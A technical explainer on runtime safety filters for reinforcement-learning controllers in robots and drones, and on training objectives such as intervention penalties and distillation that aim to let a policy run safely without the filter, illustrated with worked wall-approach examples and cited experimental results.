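# Training objectives meant to make a runtime safety filter redundant

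## What a runtime safety filter does and what it takes to make it unnecessary

A runtime safety filter is software that checks each action a learned controller proposes before the machine carries it out, passing safe actions and replacing unsafe ones. Researchers have used such filters on drones, simulated spacecraft and simulated race cars, and they usually assume the filter will stay in place for as long as the machine runs. Some researchers would rather train the controller to no longer need a filter, which they do by changing the training objective, the quantity that training tries to maximize or minimize.

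The learned controller, called a policy, is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the machine observes to a proposed action. Most policies are trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each time step the policy proposes an action, the machine (or a simulation of it) moves, and a formula written by the designers computes a number called the reward. One run of the policy in its environment is a rollout, and the sum of its rewards is the return. After a batch of rollouts, the learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by high returns become more likely, then repeats the process. For example, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained a small simulated quadrotor to fly a figure of eight. The reward at each step lay between 0 and 1 and rose as the drone came closer to its reference point. With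 50 steps a second for five seconds, the best possible return was 250. This is a task reward, which measures how well the drone does its job and contains no term for safety.

Nothing in this loop rules out a dangerous action. A policy that earns reward for speed will at some point try speeding towards a wall, and the return reflects the mistake only after the crash. To prevent the crash, a filter needs a stricter notion of safety than "no accident so far", because a fast car one metre from a barrier may already be unable to stop or turn in time. Filters use a safe set, which contains the states from which at least one sequence of actions avoids failure indefinitely. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a car on a race track, whose safe set shrinks inward from the track edges as speed rises. The paper splits a filter into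 a monitor that decides whether a proposed action preserves safety, a fallback policy that can keep the system in the safe set, and a scheme for overriding the proposal.

### The projection filter and a robot near a wall

A projection filter replaces an unsafe action with the nearest action it can certify as safe. The simplest version uses a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is non-negative on safe states. The filter accepts an action only if

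rate of change of h ≥ −a·h

where a is the barrier rate. So h may fall, but never faster than a times its present value, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all.

A robot that responds instantly to speed commands is h = 0.5 m from a wall, and a = 1 per second. When the robot drives straight at the wall at speed v, h falls at rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ a·h and the highest safe speed is 0.5 m/s. If the policy proposes 2 m/s, the filter reduces it to 0.5 m/s, a correction of 1.5 m/s.

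With one barrier condition, directly commanded velocities and no limit on the motors, the filter needs no search to find the nearest safe action. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use the known closed-form solution. If the proposal u meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone. If not, it executes

u + [(−a·h − ∇h·u) / ‖∇h‖²] ∇h

where ∇h is the gradient of h, the direction in which safety increases fastest. The bracket measures how far the proposal falls short of the condition, and the formula adds just enough motion along ∇h to make up the difference. For the robot, ∇h = −1 (moving forward reduces the distance), the shortfall is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, and the result is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 m/s. Where a system has several constraints or limited motors, the filter usually has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step instead.

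Now let the robot move in steps of 0.1 s while the policy goes on proposing 2 m/s.

| Step | Distance with the filter | Distance without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 m | 0.5 m |
| 1 | 0.450 m | 0.3 m |
| 2 | 0.405 m | 0.1 m |
| 3 | 0.365 m | collision |

The filtered robot covers a tenth of the remaining distance to the wall at each step. After k steps it is 0.5 × 0.9ᵏ metres away, so it never reaches the wall. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that h after k steps is at least (1 − aΔt)ᵏ times its starting value, minus an error that becomes negligible as the time step Δt shrinks. For a flat wall, the error is zero.

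The bound requires a·Δt to be no greater than 1. With a = 25 per second, which exceeds this limit, the filter would pass all three of the policy's proposals, including the one that hits the wall. If a is small, the filter intervenes too early. At a = 1 it starts slowing a 2 m/s robot two metres from the wall, whereas at a = 4 it would start only at half a metre.

The filter replaces any proposed speed above 0.5 m/s, whether 0.6 or 6, with the same 0.5 m/s. This side effect, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls action aliasing, matters for training.

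### Predictive filters, backup filters and shields

A barrier function is quick to evaluate but hard to find, because there is no general method for constructing one. A predictive filter plans ahead instead of relying on an explicit safe set. The filter on Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' simulated drone planned 20 steps, or 0.4 s, ahead. At each step it searched for a sequence of 20 actions that started as close as possible to the policy's proposed action, kept every predicted state within the limits with a margin for model error, and ended in a region where a known controller could keep the drone safe indefinitely. It then executed only the first action and planned again. The safety guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations from the modelling assumptions can make such a filter fail, and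 they add a recovery mechanism for that case.

A backup filter makes a simpler choice between letting the policy's action through and switching to a fixed, safe backup controller. Aerospace engineers call this design simplex run time assurance. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) describe one for a pendulum that must stay within one radian of upright. Their filter simulates the proposed action for one step and then up to 100 steps of the backup controller. If any simulated state breaks the limit, the backup controller acts in place of the policy.

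With "stop" as the backup, such a filter would allow 2 m/s at both 0.5 m and 0.3 m from the wall, because the robot could still stop after either step. At 0.1 m it would halt the robot. The barrier filter slows any proposal that is even a little too fast for the distance, whereas the backup filter changes nothing until the last moment and then cancels the proposal. Wang and colleagues regard this kind of switching as the least restrictive scheme in principle, but note that it can produce chatter and erratic motion when the policy keeps driving the system towards the boundary.

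Shields are filters for policies that choose from a list of discrete actions, such as the moves in a grid world. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a tool that computes shields in advance from a model of the environment. For every state and action, the tool calculates the risk, which is the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield removes actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 5% over 15 steps in one of the paper's examples. If every action exceeds the threshold, the shield keeps only the least risky ones. The paper also describes a version that acts after the policy has chosen and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. If a wall robot could only "advance at 2 m/s" or "stop", a shield would remove the first option at 0.1 m from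 the wall.

Real filters mix these designs. The filter in Cao and Borrelli (2026), *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, is predictive, backup-based and a projection. It protects a simulated race car by checking 57 candidate actions around the proposed one. For each candidate, it predicts 15 steps of a backup manoeuvre that brakes and steers back to the centreline. Among the candidates whose predicted path stays on the track, it returns the one closest to the proposed action.

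### Reasons for removing the filter

The most obvious complaint about runtime filters is the computation they require. A filter that solves an optimisation problem has to do so at every control step, on the robot's onboard computer. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drone simulation, a training step took 2.3 ms in the plain set-up and between 11.6 and 14.6 ms with the predictive filter and their other training changes. At 50 steps a second, the control period is only 20 ms. In a more detailed simulator, where everything else was slower too, the difference was smaller, with a step taking about 14.4 ms in the plain set-up and 16.4 ms with the filter and other changes. Computation is much less of a problem for a closed-form barrier filter, which needs only a handful of arithmetic operations.

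Sensor noise is a reason to do without even a filter that takes little compute. If the robot's range sensor reads 0.8 m when the wall is 0.5 m away, the barrier filter permits 0.8 m/s. Yang and colleagues, who run a Unitree G1 humanoid robot without a filter, cite noisy state estimation as an obstacle to using one on hardware. In simulation, their filter can use the true state while the policy learns from noisy observations, and they argue that the policy can thereby learn actions that are safe despite the noise. The policy still receives noisy observations on hardware, so their argument depends on how well it has learned.

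Safety filters can also be too cautious. Wang and colleagues point out that many valid barrier functions describe a safe set smaller than the largest possible one, so the filter forbids some harmless actions. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar problem in backup filters to their test, which checks whether the backup manoeuvre would succeed, not whether the policy would have stayed safe. For example, if a policy is about to steer round an obstacle but its backup can only brake, the filter overrides a safe swerve when braking would come too late. Some designs reduce this caution by searching for the latest moment at which the backup could still take over.

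Corrections can also cause problems later by moving the machine into states unlike those in its policy's training data. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) compared a barrier filter with one that slows a robot arm along its planned path. The barrier filter often pushed the robot into such states, from which the policy struggled to recover, and the path-keeping filter achieved a 37% higher success rate.

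Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, add a reason from formal verification. Tools that prove properties of a neural network are easier to use on the policy alone than on the policy combined with a model of the shield. They also observe that some forbidden states are unfortunate but not dangerous, and that a strict shield against these states may not be worth its drawbacks.

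None of this settles whether it is wise to remove the filter. Cao and Borrelli train their policies to drive without one but still call a runtime filter "a sensible fallback".

### Training and testing with and without the filter

The filter can be on or off during training, and on or off during the test. Leaving it off in both is ordinary reinforcement learning. Turning it on only for the test is convenient because it can be added to a finished policy, but the policy may have learned behavior that the filter then keeps interrupting. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents trained with a shield outperformed agents that received one only after training.

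Keeping the filter on during both training and deployment avoids that mismatch. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) pairs each policy at deployment with the filter from its training, so that the policy can learn to avoid needless overrides. The remaining combination, with the filter on for at least part of training and off in the test, is the one that matters for making a filter redundant. A filter-off test evaluates the trained policy with the filter removed, and the policy's safety violations in that test are its residual violations.

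An intervention and a violation are different events. If a policy drove at 2 m/s to within 0.1 m of the wall and then stopped, its action would differ from the barrier filter's at every moving step, but it would never hit anything. Researchers also measure violations differently. Cao and Borrelli report how often an episode has the car leaving the track limits or turning more than 90 degrees from the track's direction, while Yang and colleagues report how often the robot reaches its goal without a collision. Percentages from different experiments are therefore rarely comparable.

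A policy that is safe without the filter may also earn less task reward, and there are two ways to measure the loss. The effect of removing the filter is the drop in task reward when the same trained policy runs without it. The effect of training for safety is the gap in task reward between that policy, running unfiltered, and a policy trained with no safety terms. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested drone policies trained with and without safety terms, running each with and without the filter. The figures are mean returns out of 250, excluding any penalties.

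| | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without filter or penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Trained with the filter and an intervention penalty (w = 10) | 210.7 | 210.7 |

Removing the filter did not lower the average return of the policy in the lower row, although its returns varied much more from run to run. It scored 11.4 points, or about 5%, below the policy trained without safety terms. Part of that gap was unavoidable because the experimenters had set the position limits slightly inside the figure of eight. A drone had to break those limits to follow the path perfectly, and the unconstrained policy was rewarded for doing so. The returns also don't account for constraint violations, and every policy in this comparison broke some constraints once the filter was off.

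A filter is unnecessary only if the policy starts in the safe set and, at every state it visits, chooses an action that keeps it there. To match the barrier filter, the policy would have to propose no more than 0.5 m/s at 0.5 m from the wall, 0.45 m/s at 0.45 m, and so on, with no filter to correct a mistake.

Three kinds of training objective aim to make the filter unnecessary. An intervention penalty, with weight w, lowers the reward whenever the filter changes an action, so the policy gets the most reward by proposing actions the filter leaves unchanged. Distillation uses supervised learning to train the policy to output the filter's corrected actions. Switching the filter off for part of training, for instance by applying it only with probability p, exposes the policy to the consequences of its unsafe proposals.

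## Why training behind a filter does not by itself make a policy safe

The simplest way to train with a filter is to leave the learning algorithm unchanged and let the filter correct each action before the machine executes it. After each step, the algorithm stores the state, action, reward and next state, and uses these records to improve the policy. In the usual set-up, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe it, each record pairs the proposed action with the reward and next state that the corrected action produced. If the robot 0.5 m from the wall proposes 2 m/s and the filter executes 0.5 m/s, the algorithm records that 2 m/s led to 5 cm of progress and no crash.

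This does no harm if the filter stays. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training in the filtered environment converges to the best policy the safety constraints allow, provided the filter prevents every violation, restricts the policy as little as possible and remains in place at deployment. But this guarantee covers only the policy and filter together. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) points out that an optimal policy can include unsafe choices if a shield always replaces them, so the shield has to stay on after training.

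How much a policy depends on the filter varies a lot. In a navigation task by Yang and colleagues, success fell from 98.8% to 38.7% when they removed the filter from a policy trained with the filter alone. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents and found that dependence forms only sometimes. Whether it forms can depend on the random seed, as it did among their spacecraft-docking agents. Their pendulum agents trained with a backup filter and the on-policy algorithm PPO succeeded in every test without the filter, even when training included no penalty. One likely reason is that the task reward is highest when the pendulum is upright, well away from the safety limit. Where the task rewards moving towards the limit, dependence can arise in four ways.

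### Action aliasing

Half a metre from the wall, the filter reduces proposals of 0.6 and 3 m/s to 0.5 m/s. Both then earn the same reward as a proposal of 0.5 m/s, so nothing in the data favours any of the three.

Exploration can make this worse. Suppose the reward rises with speed towards the wall and the algorithm adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s to each proposal. If the policy's proposals centre on 0.5 m/s, about half fall below that speed, the filter cuts the rest to 0.5 m/s, and the robot averages 0.42 m/s. If they centre on 1 m/s, the filter cuts nearly all of them to 0.5 m/s, so the robot averages almost exactly that. Training therefore favours proposals well inside the unsafe range.

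Markgraf and colleagues give the formal account for projection filters. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network, the critic, whose output q(x, u) estimates the return after taking action u in state x. A deterministic policy improves by following the slope of q with respect to the action. If the safe actions form a convex set, the filter maps every unsafe proposal lying straight out from a boundary action u_b, perpendicular to the boundary, to u_b itself. For each such proposal u_e,

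q(x, u_e) = q(x, u_b)

so an accurate critic is flat in that direction. If the robot can also move sideways, proposals of 2 m/s and 0.6 m/s forward with the same sideways speed still lead to the same outcome, while differences in sideways speed remain visible. The policy can learn how fast to slide along the wall but not how fast to approach it. In a corner, where two limits apply at once, it may get no signal in either direction.

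The flat critic can hurt performance even with the filter on. Markgraf and colleagues ran 50 policy updates for a simulated quadrotor in one fixed state where the best action was safe. The policy settled on an unsafe action, which the filter replaced with a safe action that was not the best one.

### The filter as part of the environment or the policy

So far the filter has been part of the environment, which the algorithm treats as a black box. The filter can instead be the policy's last layer, so that the policy's output is already safe and the algorithm differentiates through the correction. In both versions, a state leads to a proposed action, the filter corrects it, and the corrected action leads to a reward and a next state.

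Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two versions share the same optimal values. To convert a safe policy into one for the filtered environment, their proof replaces each safe action with any proposal that the filter would map to it. Every such choice gives the same return. A policy that proposes 3 m/s at 0.5 m from the wall can therefore be as optimal as one that proposes 0.5 m/s, but only the slower one is safe without the filter.

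With the filter as the last layer, the critic evaluates only safe actions, so it need not be flat. The trouble moves to the chain rule. Writing Φ for the filter, π for the network before it and θ for the network's weights, the executed action responds to the weights as

∇_u Φ · ∇_θ π

For the wall, Φ(u) is the smaller of u and 0.5, so its slope is 1 below 0.5 m/s and 0 above. With sideways motion included, the matrix of slopes (the Jacobian) is

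| | Proposed forward speed | Proposed sideways speed |
|---|---|---|
| Executed forward speed | 0 | 0 |
| Executed sideways speed | 0 | 1 |

This matrix has rank one instead of two, which is known as the zero-gradient problem. Even if the critic rates 0.4 m/s above 0.5 m/s, a network proposing 3 m/s gets no gradient from that difference.

The zero gradient is the more persistent defect. A learned critic's errors may leave some slope for the policy to follow, but the Jacobian loses rank whatever the critic has learned. Markgraf and colleagues tested both versions with TD3, an algorithm for deterministic policies. The last-layer version did clearly worse on three of four tasks, and some of its runs failed to converge. With A2C, which uses a stochastic policy and a critic that evaluates only states, the two versions make identical updates.

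Another option is to store the executed action instead of the proposed one, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic on executed actions. The records are then accurate but omit unsafe proposals, so an algorithm that searches for the action with the highest estimated value may pick one for which the critic has no data.

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, show how much the choice of algorithm can matter. They trained three simulated robots behind a filter to cross an arena with four obstacles, then removed the filter. With soft actor-critic, which searches for highly rated actions, robots collided in 98.3% of episodes, although all of them reached their goals. With implicit Q-learning, which learns values only for actions the robots actually executed, they collided in 8.0%. Gadipudi and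 colleagues attribute the high collision rate with soft actor-critic to action aliasing.

### No experience of the consequences

A penalty for crashing has no effect in training if the filter prevents every collision. Gadipudi and colleagues' reward deducts 30 points for hitting an obstacle or another robot, but this penalty never applied during training with the filter. A perfect filter worsens a problem that Yang and colleagues note in ordinary reinforcement learning, where collisions are already too rare for the policy to learn enough from them.

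This problem would remain without aliasing. A filter could smoothly scale down fast proposals, giving each a different safe speed, and the policy would still never hit the wall during training.

*Guided by Guardrails* (Guerrier, Soma and colleagues, 2025) examined the critic for this effect. The simulated robot earned 10 points for reaching a goal and lost 10 for hitting an obstacle, and a collision did not end the episode. After training with only a filter, the critic gave high positive values to positions inside the obstacle. With the filter off, the robot drove through the obstacle in simulation and into it in the laboratory. Phasing the filter out during training instead made the values inside the obstacle negative. Agents trained with no filter failed to learn to reach the goal.

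A penalty for interventions may be a poor substitute for real consequences. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents played a version of Snake, and some lost 100 points for every action the shield blocked. Shielded agents did better during training, but over 1,000 games without a shield, the agent trained unshielded beat all of them, including those that had been penalized. The paper suggests that the penalty applied to moves that could lead to a collision later, whereas the unshielded agent lost points for the moves that immediately caused one.

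Hamilton and colleagues describe a possible way around this, which they left for future work. Whenever the filter intervenes, the algorithm would also simulate the rejected action and store its estimated result, so the policy could learn from crashes the filter prevented.

### States missing from the training data

Suppose the robot has momentum and the policy controls its acceleration. With the filter, the robot gets within 0.1 m of the wall only when it is moving slowly. Without the filter, braking slightly late can leave the robot 0.1 m from the wall at 2 m/s. The training data contain no such state, so the network extrapolates, and even full braking may not prevent a collision.

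Gadipudi and colleagues prove, for robots that respond directly to velocity commands, that the filtered and unfiltered paths are identical as long as every proposal satisfies the filter's conditions. They separate only after an unsafe proposal. What happens next depends on the size of the later errors. Let ν be the amount by which the policy lowers the barrier function h faster than the permitted rate a·h. If ν never exceeds some limit ν̄, and a·Δt is below 1, then

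h ≥ −ν̄ / a

at every step, however long the robot runs. With a = 1 per second, a robot that is always 0.05 m/s too fast goes at most 5 cm past the point where h = 0. If the designers put that point 10 cm from the real wall, it never touches the wall. Each 0.1 s step shrinks the effect of earlier errors by 10%.

Small errors therefore need not add up to a crash. They compound when one error takes the robot into an unfamiliar state, where the next error is larger. The bound helps only if ν stays small in the states the unfiltered robot visits, and data collected with the filter on cannot establish that. The bound is also weaker for robots with momentum. In a simulated worst case, Gadipudi and colleagues found that glancing approaches used up 8 to 10 cm of a 10 cm margin.

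Implicit Q-learning avoids rating actions it has never seen, so its 8.0% collision rate gives some idea of how much missing states matter. The rate fell to zero when Gadipudi and colleagues also trained the policy on the filter's corrections at artificial near-collision states. With sixteen robots instead of three, policies trained without those states collided in every episode. That result is harder to attribute to the filter, since data from three robots would lack crowded scenes anyway.

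### Corrections that depend on information the policy lacks

A filter can use information that the policy does not receive. Gadipudi and colleagues' training filter uses the position and proposed action of every robot, but each deployed policy receives only information about what is nearby.

For example, two robots driving towards each other with h = 0.5 m between them and a = 1 per second may close at no more than 0.5 m/s. The filter splits any correction equally between them. If both propose 1 m/s, it slows each to 0.25 m/s. If the second robot instead proposes to stand still, the filter lets the first drive at 0.75 m/s and makes the second back away at 0.25 m/s. The right output for the first robot is therefore 0.25 or 0.75 m/s, depending on a proposal it cannot see. If both cases are equally common, the best guess under squared error is 0.5 m/s. If both robots drive at this speed, they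 close at 1 m/s, which is twice the limit.

The policy can still be safe without copying the filter. Gadipudi and colleagues show that it is enough for each robot to respect its half of the limit, here 0.25 m/s, although this sometimes makes the robots slower than the filter would require.

A policy can sometimes use past observations to make up for information available only to the filter. In Yang and colleagues' work on stair climbing, the filter uses the position of the next step, which the humanoid's policy does not receive. The policy instead receives a short history of the robot's own joint and body measurements, and the robot climbed real stairs with no view of the terrain.

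### What each training objective can address

| Cause of dependence | Intervention penalty | Distillation | Filter off in part of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action aliasing | Yes, if the penalty grows with the correction | Yes | Yes, while the filter is off |
| No experience of consequences | Partly, through an artificial cost | Avoids the need for it | Yes |
| Missing states | No | Only with training examples from those states | Yes, for states the policy reaches |
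| Missing information | No | No | No |

A penalty of w times the squared correction distinguishes the two proposals at the wall: it is 0.01w for 0.6 m/s and 6.25w for 3 m/s. A fixed penalty per intervention would distinguish safe proposals from unsafe ones but would treat these two the same. Markgraf and colleagues note that when the filter is the policy's last layer, a penalty in the reward cannot repair the Jacobian. One remedy adds the squared correction directly to the policy's training loss, but this can move a proposal only as far as the boundary of the safe set. They propose a second critic that estimates future penalties from the uncorrected proposal, which can move the proposal further inside the set.

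Distillation gives the policy a target for every action it proposes, so the policy can learn without a crash or a critic that has a nonzero gradient. But if the target is 0.5 m/s, a squared-error loss penalizes 0.4 and 0.6 m/s equally, even though only 0.6 m/s is unsafe. And if the examples come only from filtered rollouts, the policy still gets no training in the states the filter kept it from reaching.

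The price of switching the filter off is violations during training, which are cheap in simulation and may be unacceptable on hardware.

Changing the training objective cannot give the policy information that its observations lack. At best, training can make the policy act cautiously about what it cannot observe. For the two robots, this means that each approaches at 0.25 m/s even when the other is standing still.

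## How a penalty on filter interventions changes what the policy learns

An intervention penalty changes the reward and leaves the rest of the learning algorithm alone. In the general form that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues give, for a proposal u and a filtered action Φ(u), the policy learns from

task reward − w · P(u, Φ(u))

where P is zero whenever the filter leaves the proposal unchanged. The designer has to choose the shape of P. A second choice is easier to overlook. During training the filter can execute its correction, or it can merely compute the correction to set the charge while the machine carries out the unsafe proposal.

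### The shape of the penalty

The coarsest penalty deducts a fixed amount at every intervention, so P = 1. This is often the only kind a shield allows. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that discrete actions may have no meaningful distance between them. With a backup filter, the distance between the proposed action and the backup can be measured, but it is a poor measure of danger. If the backup is "stop" and the robot is 0.1 m from the wall, a proposed speed of 1.1 m/s is barely too fast for a 0.1 s step, yet the correction is the full 1.1 m/s.

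The usual penalty for projection filters is the squared correction, P = ‖u − Φ(u)‖². Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues chose it after trying other penalties on their drone, and Markgraf and colleagues also use it.

The CBF-RL reward of Yang and colleagues has two parts. It adds to the task reward

w · [min(∇h·u + a·h, 0) + exp(−‖u − Φ(u)‖² / σ²) − 1]

The first part is the amount by which the policy's proposed action violates the barrier condition. The second part starts at zero and falls towards −1 as the correction grows, at a rate set by σ. If h measures distance, its gradient has length 1 and the first part is minus the size of the correction. The table gives the penalty divided by w at 0.5 m from the wall, with σ = 0.5 as in Yang and colleagues' navigation task.

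| Proposed speed | Correction | Constant | Squared | CBF-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 1 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 1 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 1 | 0.25 | 1.13 |
| 3 m/s | 2.5 m/s | 1 | 6.25 | 3.50 |

The policy is guided by how much the penalty falls when it proposes a slightly lower speed. The squared penalty is strong far past the boundary and fades to zero close to it. A proposal 0.01 m/s too fast incurs a penalty of only 0.0001w.

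A constant penalty works in the opposite way, and it affects learning only through exploration. Suppose the algorithm adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. A policy centred on 0.6 m/s will sometimes propose a safe speed, avoid the penalty and learn to slow down. If the policy is centred on 1 m/s, only about one proposal in three million is safe, so the penalty is in effect the same whatever it proposes.

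On its own, the exponential term would be flat for very small and very large corrections, and steepest at a correction of about 0.35 m/s. The barrier term supplies a slope in the flat regions, because it adds w to the penalty for every extra metre per second at any distance from the boundary. Yang and colleagues defend the exponential term as a smooth signal that cannot grow large enough to destabilize training. This is true, but the barrier term has no upper bound.

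Their penalty weight, w = 100, is large compared with the rest of the reward. Hitting an obstacle subtracts 1 point, and moving at full speed towards the goal adds 20 points a step. A policy that proposes a speed just 0.01 over the limit loses about 1 point, as much as for a collision, at every step where it does so. The same w can be mild in another experiment, because its effect depends on the units of the action and the scale of the task reward.

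The algorithm records the penalty with the proposed action. Krasowski and colleagues also describe a variant that stores two records after each intervention, one with the proposed action and the penalty, the other with the corrected action and the task reward alone. In their quadrotor benchmark, with the filter on throughout, storing only the penalized record gave higher returns and fewer interventions than storing both.

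### Whether the filter acts during training

Take the robot 0.5 m from the wall again, with a limit of 0.5 m/s, and let the task reward for one step equal the speed it actually drives. With a squared penalty and the filter acting, a proposal v above the limit earns

0.5 − w(v − 0.5)²

The filter removes any speed above the limit, so proposing a higher speed adds a penalty but no reward. Below the limit, the reward is v. The best proposal is therefore 0.5 m/s for any w above zero, whether 0.001 or 1,000. At w = 0, every faster proposal ties with it, which is action aliasing. The penalty breaks this tie without changing the best driving speed.

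If the filter only sets the charge, the robot really drives at v and earns

v − w(v − 0.5)²

This rises until the next bit of speed costs as much as it earns, at 2w(v − 0.5) = 1, so the best proposal is

v = 0.5 + 1/(2w)

That speed is 1 m/s at w = 1, 0.55 at w = 10 and 0.505 at w = 100. No finite weight lowers it to 0.5, because the squared penalty is so flat near the boundary that a little speeding always gains more reward than the penalty takes away. If the robot followed this rule at every distance with w = 10, it would be 0.05 m/s too fast throughout, and at a = 1 per second it would end up 5 cm past the point where h = 0. In a longer task, the "1" in the formula becomes the extra return from another metre per second, so the overshoot is largest where speeding increases the return most.

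A penalty proportional to the correction, rather than to its square, leaves no overshoot once w exceeds 1, because even slight speeding then adds more penalty than reward. The barrier term in CBF-RL is a penalty of this kind, which is a good reason to include it when the filter isn't acting.

A constant penalty w either removes the incentive to speed or leaves the best proposal unchanged. If the robot's top speed is 3 m/s, speeding can gain at most 2.5, so the best proposal is 0.5 m/s for any w above 2.5 and 3 m/s for any w below it. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) analyzes the corresponding problem for whole control problems, with a constant penalty for reaching a failure state, and studies the conditions on the penalty under which the optimal controller also solves the safety-constrained problem.

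The penalty-only version is still useful because it gives the policy experience of collisions and of states that a working filter would keep out of the data. Yang and colleagues train some policies with the penalty alone and others with both the penalty and the filter.

### The cost of exploration noise

Both calculations assume a policy that proposes one exact speed. Yang and colleagues use PPO, as do Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues. During training, PPO instead samples each action from a distribution around a mean. Yang and colleagues deploy the mean, so the mean has to be safe without the filter.

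Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. A mean of 0.5 m/s now produces an unsafe proposal half the time, and each one costs something. With the filter acting, a slightly higher mean gains speed only on the samples below the limit and raises the charge on those above it. The best mean is the one at which

probability of a proposal below 0.5 = 2w × average excess over 0.5

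where safe proposals count as zero excess. Solving this numerically, and doing the same for the penalty alone, gives the following best mean proposals in metres per second.

| w | Filter acts, no noise | Filter acts, noise | Penalty alone, no noise | Penalty alone, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.505 | 0.37 |

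At a penalty weight of w = 100, the deployed robot would drive 26% slower than it safely could, because it learned to leave room for noise that was present in training but not in deployment. At this weight, whether the filter acted makes little difference.

At w = 1, by contrast, the best mean is 0.59 m/s, which is unsafe, even though the filter acted throughout training. The penalty is too small to offset the speed gained by choosing a high mean. The rule that any w above zero is enough therefore fails as soon as there is noise. In this example, w must exceed about 6 for the best mean to be safe.

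When the filter is active, the share of proposals it corrects depends only on the product of w and the standard deviation. Cutting the standard deviation to 0.01 m/s at w = 100 therefore keeps that share where it was at w = 10, and it raises the best mean to 0.498 m/s. So an algorithm that reduces its exploration late in training can recover most of the lost speed if it then keeps learning for long enough.

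The noise also affects which speeds the robot practises. At w = 10, the filter corrects 41% of proposals at the best mean, and the robot executes exactly 0.5 m/s on each of those steps. Krasowski and colleagues describe this clustering as a general feature of projection, under which the agent explores the boundary of the safe set far more than its interior. They warn that the mismatch between the policy's distribution and the executed actions may cause problems for on-policy algorithms such as PPO.

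Some designers avoid the trade-off by using no penalty. *FAITH* (2026) trains its task policy through a filter and adds no safety term to the reward, on the grounds that a single policy optimizing both return and safety has to reconcile competing directions. The convergence proof in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* supports that choice, but only while the filter stays on. If the policy has to run without a filter, its training must include something that makes it prefer one of 0.5 and 3 m/s over the other.

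### Whether an optimal policy ever triggers the filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that if the filter acts in training and the reward includes the penalty, an optimal policy will never propose an action that the filter corrects. If a policy proposes an action u that the filter would correct, it could propose the corrected action Φ(u) instead. The machine would execute the same action, reach the same next state and earn the same task reward, but the policy would avoid the penalty, so the original policy was not optimal. Since the filter never changes an optimal policy's actions, removing it makes no difference.

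This argument is sound and puts no lower limit on w, but it rests on several assumptions. The first is that the filter leaves its own output unchanged, as an exact projection does. The drone's filter had softened constraints, so it could break a limit and incur a penalty when it found no other solution. Such a filter can change an action it has already corrected. Softening the constraints also weakens the link between "never corrected" and "safe". About 0.22% of the drone's training steps violated a constraint with the filter acting.

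Episodes must also start in states from which a safe action exists. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues ensure this by testing each starting state with the filter and drawing another if the state fails.

The policy must be able to propose Φ(u) exactly. Noise prevents this during training, and so does missing information. Suppose the filter can measure the distance to the wall, but the policy cannot tell whether it is 0.25 or 0.75 m, and both are equally likely. For w ≥ 1, the best single proposal with the filter acting is 0.25 + 1/(2w), or 0.30 m/s at w = 10. The policy therefore overshoots as it did in the penalty-only case, and the filter corrects the robot whenever the wall is 0.25 m away.

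The last requirement, that training finds the optimum, is the hardest to meet. At w = 0.1, lowering a proposal from 0.6 to 0.5 m/s reduces the penalty by 0.001 on a step that earns a reward of 0.5. A learning algorithm estimates returns from noisy samples and can easily miss a difference that small. The drone results fit this explanation. Without the filter, policies trained at w = 0.1 lost almost all their return, while those trained at w = 10 kept theirs on average.

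A larger penalty weight does not guarantee that the policy will trigger the filter less often. In Markgraf and colleagues' navigation task, policies trained with A2C triggered the filter about 57 times per episode without a penalty and 100 times at w = 1. Those policies were far from optimal, which Markgraf and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of balancing safety against the task, whose best path runs close to the obstacles. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues acknowledge that the weight affects the result in practice and that the final policy is not guaranteed to propose safe actions.

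### Moving the penalty into the critic or the policy loss

A penalty in the reward reaches the policy through the critic. Markgraf and colleagues separate the two contributions:

q(x, u) = q_task(x, u) − q_pen(x, u)

where q_pen is the expected discounted sum of all future charges. The penalty can therefore discourage an action that is safe now but leads to corrections later. For example, a policy that always proposes 0.5 m/s incurs no charge at 0.55 m from the wall, but it will from 0.45 m onwards. At 0.55 m, q_pen is already lower for a slower approach.

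When the filter is the last layer of the policy, the zero-gradient problem blocks this route, so Markgraf and colleagues' penalty critic learns q_pen as a separate network. Its training target for each step is

w‖u − Φ(u)‖² + γ q_pen(x′, u′)

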